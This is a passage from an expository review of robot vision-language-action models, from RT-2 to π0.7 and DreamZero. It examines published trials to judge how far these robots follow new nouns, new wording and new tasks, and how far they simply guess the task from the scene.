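Brohan and colleagues also wrote commands that require knowledge beyond the robot data. They ran each of the 38 commands five times per model, testing the four models one after another in the same conditions. The percentages below are averages for each kind of command.

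| Kind of command | Example | VC-1 | RT-1 | RT-2 (PaLM-E) | RT-2 (PaLI-X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | "move coke can near 3" | 11 | 16 | 36 | 82 |
| Reasoning | "pick a healthy drink" | 10 | 16 | 43 | 46 |
| People | "move coke can to taylor swift" | 13 | 20 | 43 | 53 |
| Average | | 11 | 17 | 40 | 60 |

The team connected VC-1, a pretrained image encoder, to an RT-1 network. The better RT-2 version succeeded more than three times as often as RT-1.

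These commands combine new nouns and new wording with familiar movements. A few test wording almost by itself, such as "mueve la manzana al vaso verde" (Spanish for "move the apple to the green cup"). The PaLI-X version succeeded in 58 percent of trials in the group with colours and foreign languages. It succeeded in 25 percent of arithmetic trials, such as moving a banana to the sum of two plus one, while the smaller PaLM-E version succeeded in 35 percent. Brohan and colleagues attribute PaLM-E's higher score to its different pretraining data.

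The symbol commands are the best evidence that the words determined the movement. In three of them, the robot had to put the same can next to an X, a 3 or a Y. If all three symbols were on the table, a vision-only policy would have been right about a third of the time at best. RT-1 succeeded in 27 percent of these trials and the PaLI-X version of RT-2 in 93 percent, or 14 out of 15. The celebrity result is weaker evidence. *OpenVLA* describes that scene as a can and photos of three celebrities, so random choice would average 5 successes in 15. RT-2 had 8, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in eleven.

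### What web data contributed

To find out where the model's ability to handle new nouns came from, the team varied the size and training of the PaLI-X version. Co-fine-tuning means training on web data alongside robot data.

| Size | Training | Unseen objects, easy | Unseen objects, hard | Average of the unseen conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5B | Robot data only, from scratch | 0 | 10 | 9 |
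| 5B | Web pretraining, then robot data only | 24 | 38 | 42 |
| 5B | Web pretraining, then co-fine-tuning | 60 | 38 | 44 |
| 55B | Web pretraining, then robot data only | 60 | 62 | 52 |
| 55B | Web pretraining, then co-fine-tuning | 70 | 62 | 63 |

Web pretraining made a large difference, though the 9 percent baseline is unfairly low because a 5-billion-parameter network is difficult to train from scratch on robot data. The much smaller RT-1 reached 32 percent without a vision-language backbone. The evidence for co-fine-tuning is more mixed than the paper's conclusion that it helps at either size. At 5 billion parameters, it raised the average by only two points because results were much better on easy objects but worse on new backgrounds. It made no difference on hard objects at either size.

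Brohan and colleagues acknowledge that web data gave the robot no new motions. RT-2 did poorly at wiping with a towel, using tools, folding, and grasping an object by a particular part such as the handle. They also describe failures in Language Table, where the robot pushes objects around a table. After training only on blocks, the robot was asked to push a pen or a banana. It followed the instruction by going to the correct object, but lacked the skill to control it. The pen rolled off the table, and the banana moved unpredictably because the robot pushed it far from its centre of mass.

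### Octo, with words or with pictures

*Octo* (Ghosh, Walke and colleagues, 2024) presents a policy that accepts either an instruction or a goal image, which shows how the scene should look at the end. Octo isn't strictly a VLA, because it has a pretrained language encoder but no vision-language backbone. The larger version has only 93 million parameters. Octo learned from 800,000 robot episodes, and training randomly hid either the instruction or the goal image so that the policy could work with just one.

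In its main language tests, Octo performed two familiar tasks on each of three robots, with ten trials per task. Its success rate was 29 percent higher than that of RT-1-X, a version of RT-1 trained on data from many kinds of robot. The trials varied object positions, lighting and distractors but used no new nouns or verbs. A policy that ignored the instruction could have succeeded wherever the visible objects were enough to identify the task, for example if a carrot and a plate appeared together only when the instruction was "place the carrot on plate".

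On one of the robots, the team also compared goal images with language instructions, and success was 25 percent higher with goal images. The same network made the movements in both cases, so some of the failures with language probably didn't come from a lack of skill. The comparison somewhat favors images because they also show where the object should end up. Ghosh and colleagues give this as the likely reason for the gap in one place, and in another they blame the training data, only 56 percent of which had language labels. A larger language encoder did not help, which they attribute to the lack of rich, free-form labels in most robot datasets.

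The smaller Octo model was also tested on different kinds of novelty, with 20 trials in each category. It succeeded in 85 percent of trials on familiar tasks, 80 percent with novel objects, 40 percent in a novel environment and 5 percent with a novel skill. The 80 percent does not show success with new nouns, because the novel-object tasks, putting bread on a plate and a spoon on a glove, used goal images and the robot never had to connect the word "bread" to anything.

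### OpenVLA and the same scene with two instructions

The OpenVLA team ran the most informative of these early tests. They placed two candidate objects in front of a small robot arm at a toy kitchen sink and gave it an instruction for one, then restored the starting state and gave it the instruction for the other. They used five starting states, giving ten trials per pair. A robot that only moved towards the correct object earned half a point.

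| Paired instructions | RT-1-X | Octo | RT-2-X | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the eggplant / red bottle into the pot | 2.5 | 4 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Lift the cheese / red chili pepper | 1.5 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Put the blue cup / pink cup on the plate | 5 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| Total out of 30 | 9 | 12 | 25.5 | 27 |

RT-2-X is RT-2's successor, trained on data from several kinds of robot. A vision-only policy with perfect motor skills would get about 15 of the 30 points, since it would do the same thing for both instructions in a pair. Both VLAs scored far above that, while RT-1-X and Octo scored below it. RT-1-X and Octo may have neglected the instructions, handled the objects poorly, or both.

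These pairs also included something close to a new instruction–scene pairing. People had demonstrated seven tasks at this sink, among them "put eggplant into pot", but none with a red bottle. If OpenVLA had simply repeated the familiar task, it could have earned at most 5 of the 10 points for that pair. It earned 7.5, so at least 2.5 came from the five trials with the bottle, and for RT-2-X the figure is at least 3.5. Moreover, every demonstration at this sink began with the gripper directly above the target object, so the first image already revealed the target. Those demonstrations gave the models almost no reason to use the instruction. They must have acquired the habit from other recordings or from their backbones. (In the paired tests the gripper started from a fixed position, so this cue was missing.)

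Other tasks in the same evaluation tested new nouns and new instructions without pairing them. On four such tasks, RT-2-X earned 15.5 of 40 points and OpenVLA 14.5. This one-point difference is too small to support *OpenVLA*'s claim that RT-2-X's advantage comes from its web data. Low scores on these tasks also don't always reflect poor language understanding. Nearly every policy failed at "Lift white tape" because most pushed the gripper into the middle of the ring. RT-1-X, the weakest model in the paired trials, scored highest at taking purple grapes out of a pot, with 6 of 10, so that task may require little understanding of language.

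During development, the team also compared two vision-language models, IDEFICS-1 and LLaVA, as backbones for the policy. The two versions did about equally well in scenes with one object, but with several objects the LLaVA version's success rate was 35 percentage points higher. Testing only single-object scenes would have missed this difference.

The team also fine-tuned several models on a new robot arm. For three of the tasks, they put random combinations of three objects on the table and chose the target at random, so a model could not infer the target from the scene. A policy that moved perfectly but ignored the instruction would score about 33 percent. The results table gives scores in percent, including half credit for touching the correct object first.

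| Task | Diffusion Policy | Octo | OpenVLA without robot pretraining | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the named object onto a plate | 25.0 | 41.7 | 8.3 | 75.0 |
| The same with three unseen objects | 8.3 | 8.3 | 33.3 | 58.3 |
| Knock the named object over | 33.3 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Cover the named object with a towel | 16.7 | 91.7 | 41.7 | 50.0 |

Diffusion Policy, which learns from the new demonstrations alone, did best overall on tasks with a single instruction but scored at or below chance here. Octo beat OpenVLA on two of the three tasks with familiar objects, so a network without a vision-language backbone can learn to depend on the instruction if its demonstrations require it. But when all three objects were unseen, Octo scored 8.3 percent and OpenVLA 58.3 percent. It looks as though the demonstrations taught the models to use the noun, while OpenVLA's backbone supplied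 the meaning of nouns that were not in the demonstrations. Each model had only six trials on unseen objects, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

### π0 and π0.5, from single commands to whole rooms

Physical Intelligence's 2024 tests of π0 focused more on following step-by-step commands than on novelty. The robot cleared a table, set a table or packed groceries while a person told it which object to take next and where to put it. The company had fine-tuned π0 on recordings labeled with commands of this kind. Over ten trials per task, π0 followed the commands significantly more accurately than π0-small, a model with 470 million parameters and no vision-language pretraining. The person's commands also improved π0's performance on the whole task but gave π0-small no overall improvement. The developers acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of pretraining from that of size.

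With many items on the table, a vision-only policy could have matched the commands only by luck. It could still have scored well on clearing the table, because a table counts as clear once every item is in the right bin, whatever the order. π0's table-clearing score is therefore much weaker evidence of instruction following than its accuracy on single commands.

The same problem affects the best-known result for its successor. *π0.5* (2025) describes mobile robots cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots consistently succeeded at putting dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials per task. Each task took two to five minutes. This is an impressive test of new scenes, but it does little to test new instructions, because a robot that sees dishes on the counter and an empty sink can more or less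 guess the job.

A separate experiment tested the nouns in instructions by having the robot pick a named object from a kitchen counter and put it in a drawer or sink. The team recorded how often it selected the right object, which they call the language following rate, and how often it also put the object in the right place. Some objects were new examples of familiar categories, and others belonged to categories absent from the robot data. Because the counter held several objects, a vision-only policy could have selected the right one only by chance.

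The team trained versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They gave each version the same number of unique training samples, so the data differed in variety but not amount. Both rates rose steadily with the number of locations, faster for familiar categories than for unseen ones. The researchers attribute this to the new household items that each new home brings. The result fits the account of vision shortcuts, since memorizing which task goes with which room helps less when the training data covers many objects in many rooms. But the experiment varied rooms and objects together, so it can't show which mattered.

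Removing web data from training made no significant difference to the robot's performance on the household chores, but it made the robot significantly worse at selecting objects from unseen categories. As with OpenVLA's backbones, the benefit to instruction following did not show up in tests where the robot could do well without following instructions closely.

π0.5 also handles instructions differently from π0. Black, Brown and colleagues, in *π0.5*, split the policy into two steps:

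π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) · π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ)

Here o is the observation, ℓ is the user's command and ℓ̂ is a subtask that the model writes. Given "place the dishes in the sink", the model might write "pick up the cup" and then generate movements for that subtask. The movements depend on the user's command only through the subtask. The subtask therefore resembles a separable goal, because in principle an operator could replace it without changing the rest of the network. Only an experiment can show whether the movements actually change when the subtask does. Physical Intelligence's experts did steer the robot this way, choosing one subtask after another in real time, and the company used the recordings to train the model to choose better subtasks.

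These findings are compatible with the tape and mustard result because Fang and colleagues had fine-tuned their π0.5 almost entirely on the tape, while Physical Intelligence tested a model trained on data from about a hundred homes. In that model's early training, 97.6 percent of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, including web data and other robots.

### Trials by other users

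Developers choose the tasks and wording for their own tests, so trials by other people are a useful check. *Evaluating π0 in the Wild* (2025), from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, reports more than 300 trials of π0-FAST-DROID in a kitchen. This model is a version of π0 fine-tuned on DROID, a large public dataset from one type of robot arm. The testers improvised tasks as they went, and they warn that the trials were not a rigorous benchmark. On average, the robot got 42.3 percent of the way through a task. It fully completed 24 percent of pick-and-place trials.

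The robot responded inconsistently to wording. When told to "close the toilet", it wandered aimlessly and never closed the toy toilet, but it succeeded every time when told to "close the white lid of the toilet". A vision-only policy would have done the same thing in both cases, so the robot was using the words, but it did not treat the two descriptions as the same task. It also failed to follow brand names, so the testers had to identify groceries by colour.

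The testers also tried nonsense instructions. The robot picked up marker pens when given a long string of random letters, and reached repeatedly for blocks when given "xxx". Markers make up about a sixth of the objects in DROID, which could explain the first result. Without a usable instruction, the robot seems to fall back on something like the vision-only prior, doing whatever people most often did in similar scenes. But nonsense text is not the same as a missing instruction, because the network still has to process it, and the two strings led to different behaviour.

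The robot also had trouble with instructions about how to move. When asked to fold a newspaper, it always tried to fold from left to right, and it made no progress when the testers specified right to left. When it carried a bottle too low and hit the rim of a bowl, asking it to lift the bottle higher did not help. However, it got 80 percent of the way through folding a T-shirt from right to left.

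*RoboArena* (2025) was designed to make such trials more systematic. An evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which policies they are. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, states a preference and explains it. The researchers tested seven policies trained on DROID, including versions of π0, and collected 4,284 episodes.

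Blind trials in which evaluators choose the tasks protect well against flattering demonstrations, but they are less useful for judging whether a robot follows instructions. RoboArena compares different policies on the same instruction, rather than changing the instruction given to one policy as the OpenVLA team did. Distractors are optional, and a policy that guesses the task from the scene gets full marks whenever it guesses correctly. The ranking therefore combines how well policies handle new nouns, new wording and new scenes with how dexterous they are.

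Newer models have overtaken the ones in these trials. π0-FAST ranks 18th and π0 ranks 20th on the leaderboard of NVIDIA's RoboLab benchmark, whose rankings correlate strongly with RoboArena's.

Some users have little need for instruction following. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes how Siemens repeatedly fine-tuned π0.5 for one job at a factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot takes a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and tucks it into a cardboard package. Because the robot has only this job, a vision-only policy would work just as well.

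### New nouns and new verbs

In all these tests, robots handled new nouns much better than new verbs. RT-2 succeeded in 91 to 93 percent of seen tasks and 62 to 84 percent of tasks with unseen objects, a drop of between 9 and 29 points. Brohan and colleagues give no success rate for new motions, only a list of things the robot did badly. Octo succeeded in 80 percent of tests with novel objects and 5 percent of tests with novel skills, but the object tests used goal images, so these figures compare recognizing things with moving in new ways, not nouns with verbs.

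The choice of tasks makes the gap hard to measure. Brohan and colleagues list roughly 130 instructions for unseen conditions, and about nine in ten begin with "pick" or "move", verbs that were in the robot data. A few use verbs that were not in the training labels, such as "drop coke can into sink" and "point at sponge". These are split between the easy and hard sets for unseen environments, and the paper has no separate score for them.

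New relations between objects fall in between. Robots had been trained to move an apple near a plate but never onto it, and OpenVLA and RT-2-X each completed "place apple on plate" in four of five trials. RT-1-X and Octo never did. At the toy sink, where "stack blue cup on pink cup" was an unseen instruction, RT-2-X scored 5.5 out of 10 and OpenVLA 4.5. Both tasks need a different end point but little new movement. In the Pennsylvania group's tests with a newspaper and a bottle, the instructions required a change in the movement itself, and π0-FAST did not make it.

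In a fair comparison, the robot would be told to perform an unfamiliar action on a familiar object, with other actions equally possible and the necessary movement within its abilities. None of the tests from RT-2 to π0.5 isolated this case, though later tests of π0.7 evaluated new tasks more directly. The earlier trials show only that a robot with a good backbone and varied training can often use an unfamiliar noun to choose what to reach for, even when another object is within reach.

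## Real-robot tests with new tasks and with instructions that contradict the training data

The trials from RT-2 to π0.5 did not show whether a robot can carry out a task that nobody demonstrated, or obey an instruction that contradicts what demonstrators always did in a scene. In April 2026 Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on both and compared it with its predecessors, π0.5 and π0.6. π0.7 did clearly better on most of these tests, and the team credits much of the improvement to the model's training prompts.

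### Richer prompts

The recordings used to train π0.7 include failures, clumsy demonstrations and runs by the company's own earlier models. Ai and colleagues argue that a network trained naively on such a mixture would average different strategies. Flow matching can keep the strategies apart, but then the robot would sometimes pick a bad one. π0.7's prompts therefore label each recording's subtasks, quality, mistakes and length.

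Given the information bound, these labels should make the robot's behaviour depend more on its prompt. Suppose two recordings start with the same shirt in the same position, and one operator folds it neatly while the other fumbles. The next movement can't be predicted from the images and the command "fold the shirt" alone. The quality score makes it easier to predict, so a network that uses the score gets a lower loss. Subtask labels work in a similar way. After closing a drawer in a messy kitchen, the robot might pick up a plate or wipe the counter. Both actions fit the command "clean the kitchen", but a label for the next few seconds specifies which one comes next.

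A laundry experiment suggests that π0.7 uses the labels for speed and quality. The team trained eight models on the best 30, 50 or 80 percent of its folding data or on all of it, in each case with and without these labels. The models with labels kept improving as worse data was added, while those without could get worse. But a network can learn to use a quality score without learning to use the nouns in an instruction. In tests, the team always asks for top quality, no mistakes and a fast pace, so only the words and any subgoal images distinguish tasks.

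Subgoal images come from a separate network, which the team calls a world model. It has 14 billion parameters and is based on BAGEL, an off-the-shelf model for generating and editing images. It uses the current camera images and the subtask text to generate pictures of how the scene should look at the end of the subtask. The policy receives these pictures along with the text. The system generates new pictures when the subtask changes, or after four seconds if it hasn't. Generating each set takes 1.25 seconds on four high-end graphics processors.

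Training goes much faster with subgoal images, because a picture of the near future largely determines the movement. Ai and colleagues include these images in only a quarter of the training examples, because a network that always had them could learn to predict the movement with little use of the instruction.

### Unfamiliar rooms and unusual descriptions

The broadest test took place in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot received three to six instructions in a row, for jobs such as tidying, opening furniture and wiping up spills. π0.7 followed a significantly larger share of the instructions than π0.5 or π0.6. The rooms were messy and allowed many different tasks, so a robot could not easily guess the instruction from the images. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can hardly quantify how new the instructions were, because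 the training data was so large and varied.

A second test, on an office desk, better separates language understanding from manipulation skill. Half of the test used standard instructions that resembled the training labels, such as "pick up the spoon" or "put the spoon to the left of the fork". The other half described objects in unusual ways, such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate". All the models succeeded with the standard instructions. With the unusual ones, π0.7 did significantly better than its predecessors, and better still when it was given subgoal images.

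Picking up "the object I would use to eat soup" takes the same movement as picking up the spoon. The older models could make that movement, so the description probably caused their failures. This is good evidence that π0.7 handles new wording better, but it doesn't show that the robot can do anything new with the spoon.

### Reversed tasks

Ai and colleagues then chose two tasks that the training data showed being done in only one way. When the company's robots clear a table, they put trash in a trash bin and dishes in a dish bin. In the reversed version, the robot had to put the trash in the dish bin and the dishes in the trash bin. It had twelve objects to sort, seven of them dishes or utensils, and earned a point for each one it sorted as instructed. The other task is normally to move food from a fridge to a microwave. The team told the robot to move a plate of food from the microwave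 to the fridge instead, a task for which they had collected no data.

π0.5 and π0.6 struggled with both tasks, and π0.7 did significantly better. The sorting task is close to a pure new pairing, because the objects, the bins and the movements are all familiar. A robot that kept to its habit would score 0 out of 12, and one that chose bins at random would average 6. A policy with only a vision-only prior has no way to do well here, so π0.7's improvement is strong evidence that the instruction can override what the images suggest.

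The fridge task is harder to interpret because of its scoring. A robot gets four of the six points for opening and closing the two doors, and the other two for taking the plate out of the microwave and putting it in the fridge, so it could score 67 percent without moving the plate. Part of the reversed task may also have been familiar, since one of the paper's sample prompts has a robot take a plate of food out of a microwave and put it on a dining table.

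Both tests used π0.7 straight after its broad training. The π0.5 model that took the tape instead of the mustard had just been fine-tuned almost entirely on the tape, so the reversed tasks can't show whether π0.7 would still follow instructions after such narrow training.

### Goals supplied as pictures

Ai and colleagues found that subgoal images were critical to π0.7's success on the fridge task, and they credit the world model's pretraining on web images. With subgoal images, the policy receives both the instruction and a picture that the world model has made from it, so the instruction can affect the movement through either. If the robot succeeds only with the picture, the world model probably turns the unusual instruction into a goal, and the policy only has to make the scene match the picture.

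This division of labour makes sense given how the two networks were trained. The world model's training included image-editing data, where the same photograph could be paired with many different instructions. Ignoring the instructions would give an image editor a high loss, but it often adds very little to a robot policy's loss, because the task can usually be inferred from the scene. Training therefore pushed the world model much harder to use the instructions, although its data also included some of the robot recordings.

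The whole system may therefore have a separable goal even if the policy's language input is not one. An operator can type a new instruction, the world model can generate an image of the result, and the policy can use its existing skills to reach it. Octo's results are consistent with this, since it did better with goal images than with instructions. But the approach depends on the world model generating the right image, and it needs a second network almost three times the size of the policy.

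π0.7 did not need subgoal images for every task, and on short new tasks it did about equally well with and without them. A more direct test of the language input would be to give the policy a picture of one goal and a sentence describing another, and see which it pursues.

### New tasks and spoken coaching

The new tasks for π0.7 come closer to testing new verbs than any of the tests of models from RT-2 to π0.5. The short tasks were pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a rice cooker, wiping office items such as a ruler and headphones, and spinning objects such as a desk fan. Physical Intelligence had collected no data for any of them, and Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 could often do them from a simple prompt. Some of the movements were probably familiar. For example, π0.7 can also scoop coffee beans into a grinder, so scooping rice mainly required a known movement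 with different objects.

A single instruction was not enough for longer tasks. In a demonstration on the project page, the robot received the prompt "load a sweet potato into the air fryer". It made a few false starts and did part of the task, but Ai and colleagues report that it didn't finish. It did much better when a person gave it step-by-step commands such as "open the air fryer with the left hand" and "pick up the sweet potato with the right hand". The team tested this coaching on three kitchen tasks that had no training episodes in the company's robot data.

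| Task | Points | What earns a point |
|---|---|---|
| Load an air fryer | 4 | Opening it, picking up a sweet potato, putting it in, closing the fryer |
| Unload an air fryer | 2 | Getting all the imitation fries out, getting them all onto a plate |
| Toast a bagel | 7 | Opening the toaster oven, inserting the bagel, closing the oven, turning the knob, fetching a plate, taking out the toast, putting it on the plate |

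With coaching, π0.7 made much more progress than π0.5 and π0.6, which did very poorly, and subgoal images helped further. However, the person coaching works out the order of the steps, notices when each one is complete and chooses the next. The robot has to connect a short command to the right handle or object and produce a suitable movement. π0.7 is evidently good at this, but the failed attempt with the single prompt suggests that it is much worse at turning a new overall goal into steps.

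The team then used the coaching sessions to train a high-level policy, a second network that generates the next command from the scene. With this network in place of the person, the robot did roughly as well on five tasks, including the three in the table and the reversed fridge task. The high-level policy had by then been trained on each of these tasks, but the network that moves the arms still had no demonstrations of them.

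### How new is a new task?

Ai and colleagues put π0.7's success rate at 60 to 80 percent on unseen tasks and unseen combinations of task and robot, and often above 90 percent on seen tasks. RT-2's success rate dropped similarly from seen tasks to unseen objects, so π0.7 seems to handle new tasks about as well as RT-2 handled new objects, though the tests are too different for a close comparison.

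The range also covers two kinds of novelty, new robot bodies and new instructions. π0.7 folded T-shirts with an 80 percent success rate on a pair of industrial arms for which the company had no folding data. Ten expert operators trying the same task for the first time succeeded in 80.6 percent of trials. This is an impressive transfer of skill to a new body, but it doesn't test whether the model follows new instructions, because "fold the shirt" is not a new one.

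It is difficult even to establish that a task is "unseen". The team calls a task unseen if it did not deliberately collect data for it, and admits that related skills may be in the dataset under another label or as part of another task. Ai and colleagues looked for the source of the air fryer behaviour and, "after a lot of searching", found two of their own episodes in which a robot closes an air fryer, one of them labelled "push the frying basket into the airfryer". They also found recordings in DROID, and judged all of these quite different from what their robot did.

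The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes this. In the DROID clip, the arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which has almost the same structure as loading a sweet potato. The Decoder compares this to data contamination in language models, where test questions resemble the training text. The objection is fair, and loading the air fryer is not a good example of a wholly new task. But π0.7 could not simply have replayed the clip, because it was controlling a mobile robot with two different arms and had to adapt the steps to that robot and to another kitchen.

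Ai and colleagues reply that remixing known skills is the essence of compositional generalization, and that the user benefits equally either way. They are right if the question is whether a robot can do useful things without new data. The difference matters more for predicting what the robot will do with the next instruction, because a robot that depends on close matches in its data will fail where there are none. Close matches are less of a concern for the reversed tasks, because a few stray recordings of plates going into the trash would hardly outweigh all the recordings of them going into the dish bin.

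Another experiment tested whether varied data helps with unseen tasks. The team trained one version of π0.7 without the 20 percent of its data that had the most diverse tasks, and another without a random 20 percent. Although both had the same amount of data, the version without the diverse data did significantly worse on some of the short new tasks, so variety evidently matters. But the diverse data probably also included more recordings that happen to resemble the test tasks, so the result doesn't show whether removing it made the model less able to recombine skills or just took away its closest examples.

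### Robots that predict video

Other researchers make the predicted picture central to the whole policy. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, present DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter robot model from NVIDIA. Its backbone is a video generator instead of a vision-language model. A world action model, as they call it, predicts both a short video of what will happen next and the movements that go with it. They write this as

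π(v′, a | v, ℓ, q) = π(v′ | v, ℓ, q) · π(a | v, v′, q)

where v is the images so far, v′ the coming video, ℓ the instruction, q the robot's joint positions and a the movements. The instruction appears only in the first factor. Once the video is fixed, the second factor only has to work out which movements would produce it. In practice a single network generates both together, so the instruction could still affect the movements in other ways. But Ye and colleagues found that most failures came from errors in the video, and that the robot faithfully carried out whatever the video showed. A wrong goal in the video would therefore lead to competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

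The team compared DreamZero with two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, on a two-armed mobile robot, the AgiBot G1. All the models trained on the same 500 hours of varied recordings from 22 places, and the VLAs had already been trained on thousands of hours of other robot data. Every test took place in new surroundings with new objects. The ten unseen tasks included ironing, untying shoelaces and taking a hat off a mannequin. The team also trained DreamZero on DROID and tested it on 20 tasks whose verbs never occur in that dataset.

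| Test | DreamZero | Pretrained VLAs |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, ten seen tasks, average progress | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, ten unseen tasks, average progress | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| DROID, 20 unseen verbs, average progress | 49% | GR00T N1.6 31%, π0.5 33% |
| DROID, 20 unseen verbs, full success | 22.5% | GR00T N1.6 12.5%, π0.5 7.5% |

DreamZero made more than twice as much progress as the VLAs on both the seen and the unseen AgiBot tasks, and both kinds of model made roughly two fifths less progress on the unseen ones. These results show that DreamZero is better at controlling this robot in new places, but they provide little evidence that it has a special advantage with new instructions. The DROID success rates come from only 40 trials per model, in which the models succeeded nine, five and three times.

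Ye and colleagues also observed that the pretrained VLAs often reached for objects and tried to grasp them regardless of the instruction. This looks like widespread instruction neglect, with the robot falling back on the most common behaviour in its training. It also explains how the VLAs earned partial credit on tasks they never completed. The observation is informal, and the team does not report how often this happened.

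DreamZero's best results leave some doubt about how much it used the instructions. It made 85.7 percent progress at removing the hat from the mannequin and 59.2 percent at shaking hands. Both tasks can be guessed from the scene, which shows a mannequin wearing a hat or an outstretched hand, so a video model trained on web footage might predict the right event from the image alone. Giving DreamZero a different instruction in front of the same mannequin would show whether it was relying on the image.

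Training on video of a new task can also help, even without recorded robot movements. Average progress rose from 38.3 percent to 54.3 percent after adding 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the unseen tasks, and to 55.4 percent after adding 20 minutes of video of another robot doing them. The standard errors are between 7.6 and 10.4 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. DreamZero also benefited from varied robot data, making 50 percent progress on easy pick-and-place tasks after training on 500 hours of varied recordings, compared with 33 percent after 500 hours of repetitive ones.

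Dream Labs, a company that some of the DreamZero researchers have since founded, claims in *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) that its new model, Dream-1, can do unseen tasks on robots it has never controlled. Its clips show the model hanging up a mug, folding a placemat and putting an egg in a carton. Selected clips can show that a robot did a task at least once, but not how often it follows a new instruction.

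### A separate planner in Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* makes a similar claim for the company's latest VLA, released in July 2026. It says the model can complete a variety of tasks "even if it hasn't been trained on them before", but gives no trial results to support this. According to eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, a blog post by a software vendor, DeepMind's published success rates are for dexterity, such as 89.6 percent for precise insertion with a gripper and 40 percent for sealing a ziplock bag with a robot hand. A robot needs such skills to carry out a new instruction, but these figures don't measure whether it follows one.

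Google DeepMind published more relevant figures for the previous version in *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, which reports average progress scores, where 1 means complete success. The model scored 0.83 under familiar conditions, 0.81 with visual changes, 0.76 with new instructions, 0.70 with new tasks and 0.54 with new actions. The low score for new actions fits the pattern since RT-2 of robots handling new words and scenes better than new movements.

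In the newer system, a reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 takes the user's request, plans the steps, has the VLA carry them out and checks the progress (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Parada credits this set-up, not the VLA alone, with the ability to generalize to new goals. It resembles π0.7 with a coach. If the planner only requests steps that the VLA can already perform, the robot may complete a new task even though the VLA works as a task selector.

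### General-purpose language models at the controls

In September 2026, people began controlling robot arms without a robot policy, after finding that OpenAI's newly released general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, could do so directly. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, explains that Astra specifies exactly where the gripper should move, whereas earlier language models gave high-level commands to a robotics model. Astra was briefly the top-rated model on the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of specialized models such as π0.5, which is two generations older than π0.7.

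If Astra hasn't been trained on demonstrations in a scene, it has no learned behavior specific to that scene to repeat, so its failures differ from those of VLAs. In trials described in 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The article attributes the difference to weak control of contact and force. This is a capability failure, roughly the opposite of an arm smoothly picking up the wrong object.

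Tests at a Chinese robotics company gave similar results. *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子* (母, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Xu Huazhe, found Astra good at generalizing to new meanings and positions but weaker at physical interaction. It could pick up a chopstick, turn it and hand it over, but it could not push things with chopsticks, stack boxes or fold clothes. Xu's company sells robots and has an interest in concluding that specialized models are still necessary, but the puzzle results support him.

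*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes trials by the data company Toloka on a two-armed robot. When Astra decided on the movements itself, it succeeded in 90 percent of trials on a test of choosing the right object, compared with 30 percent for conventional control software. When it had to choose from a list of ready-made movements on the basis of written descriptions, it succeeded in only 25 percent of trials on an easier test. It also had less visual information in the second set-up, which may explain part of the difference.

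Astra is too slow and expensive to replace VLAs for now. 虎嗅网's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that one round of computation takes Astra 18.56 seconds, while π0.7 needs at most 0.127 seconds to produce its next chunk of movement. Putting a pen in a holder took Astra four hours and cost 55 dollars. Toropov reports a lower cost of about five dollars per episode.

A compromise is to let the VLA propose movements and have a language model judge them. When Astra reviewed a VLA's candidate actions, the success rate rose from 5.83 to 25.83 percent without new data or retraining, according to 虎嗅网. Anthropic also tested language models as supervisors of a VLA. Earlier models made the robot perform much worse than it did alone, and the best current ones recover most, but not all, of that loss. The strongest models do help on tasks that the VLA can't do alone. However, a supervisor that only chooses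 among the VLA's proposals can't supply a missing skill or correct the robot when every proposal reaches for the wrong object.

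## Simulation tests that delete, scramble or reword the instruction

A robot that carries out a familiar task on command may be using the instruction or only the scene. One way to find out is to remove or change the instruction and keep everything else the same. This is easy in a simulator, which can restore exactly the same starting state thousands of times. Researchers have deleted instructions, replaced them with nonsense, reworded them and surrounded them with small talk. Their results seem to conflict. Some teams conclude that VLAs ignore language, while others find that replacing a single word with a synonym can make a VLA fail, which shouldn't happen if it ignores language.

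### What each change can reveal

If the demonstrations in a scene always showed the same task, three kinds of policy could complete it equally well but would react differently to changes in the instruction.

| Change to the instruction | Policy that understands it | Policy that ignores it | Policy that needs the exact training sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted or replaced with nonsense | Can only guess from the scene | Does the usual task | Hard to predict |
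| Reworded | Does the usual task | Does the usual task | Often fails |
| Replaced with another task's instruction | Stops doing the usual task | Does the usual task | Stops doing the usual task |

Results from deleting or scrambling the instruction are hard to interpret. Every training recording came with a proper sentence, so an empty or garbled instruction is itself unfamiliar input, and the robot may fail because that input disrupted the network rather than because the goal was missing. A robot that succeeds evidently didn't need the instruction for that task, but it might still have obeyed a clear instruction to do something else.

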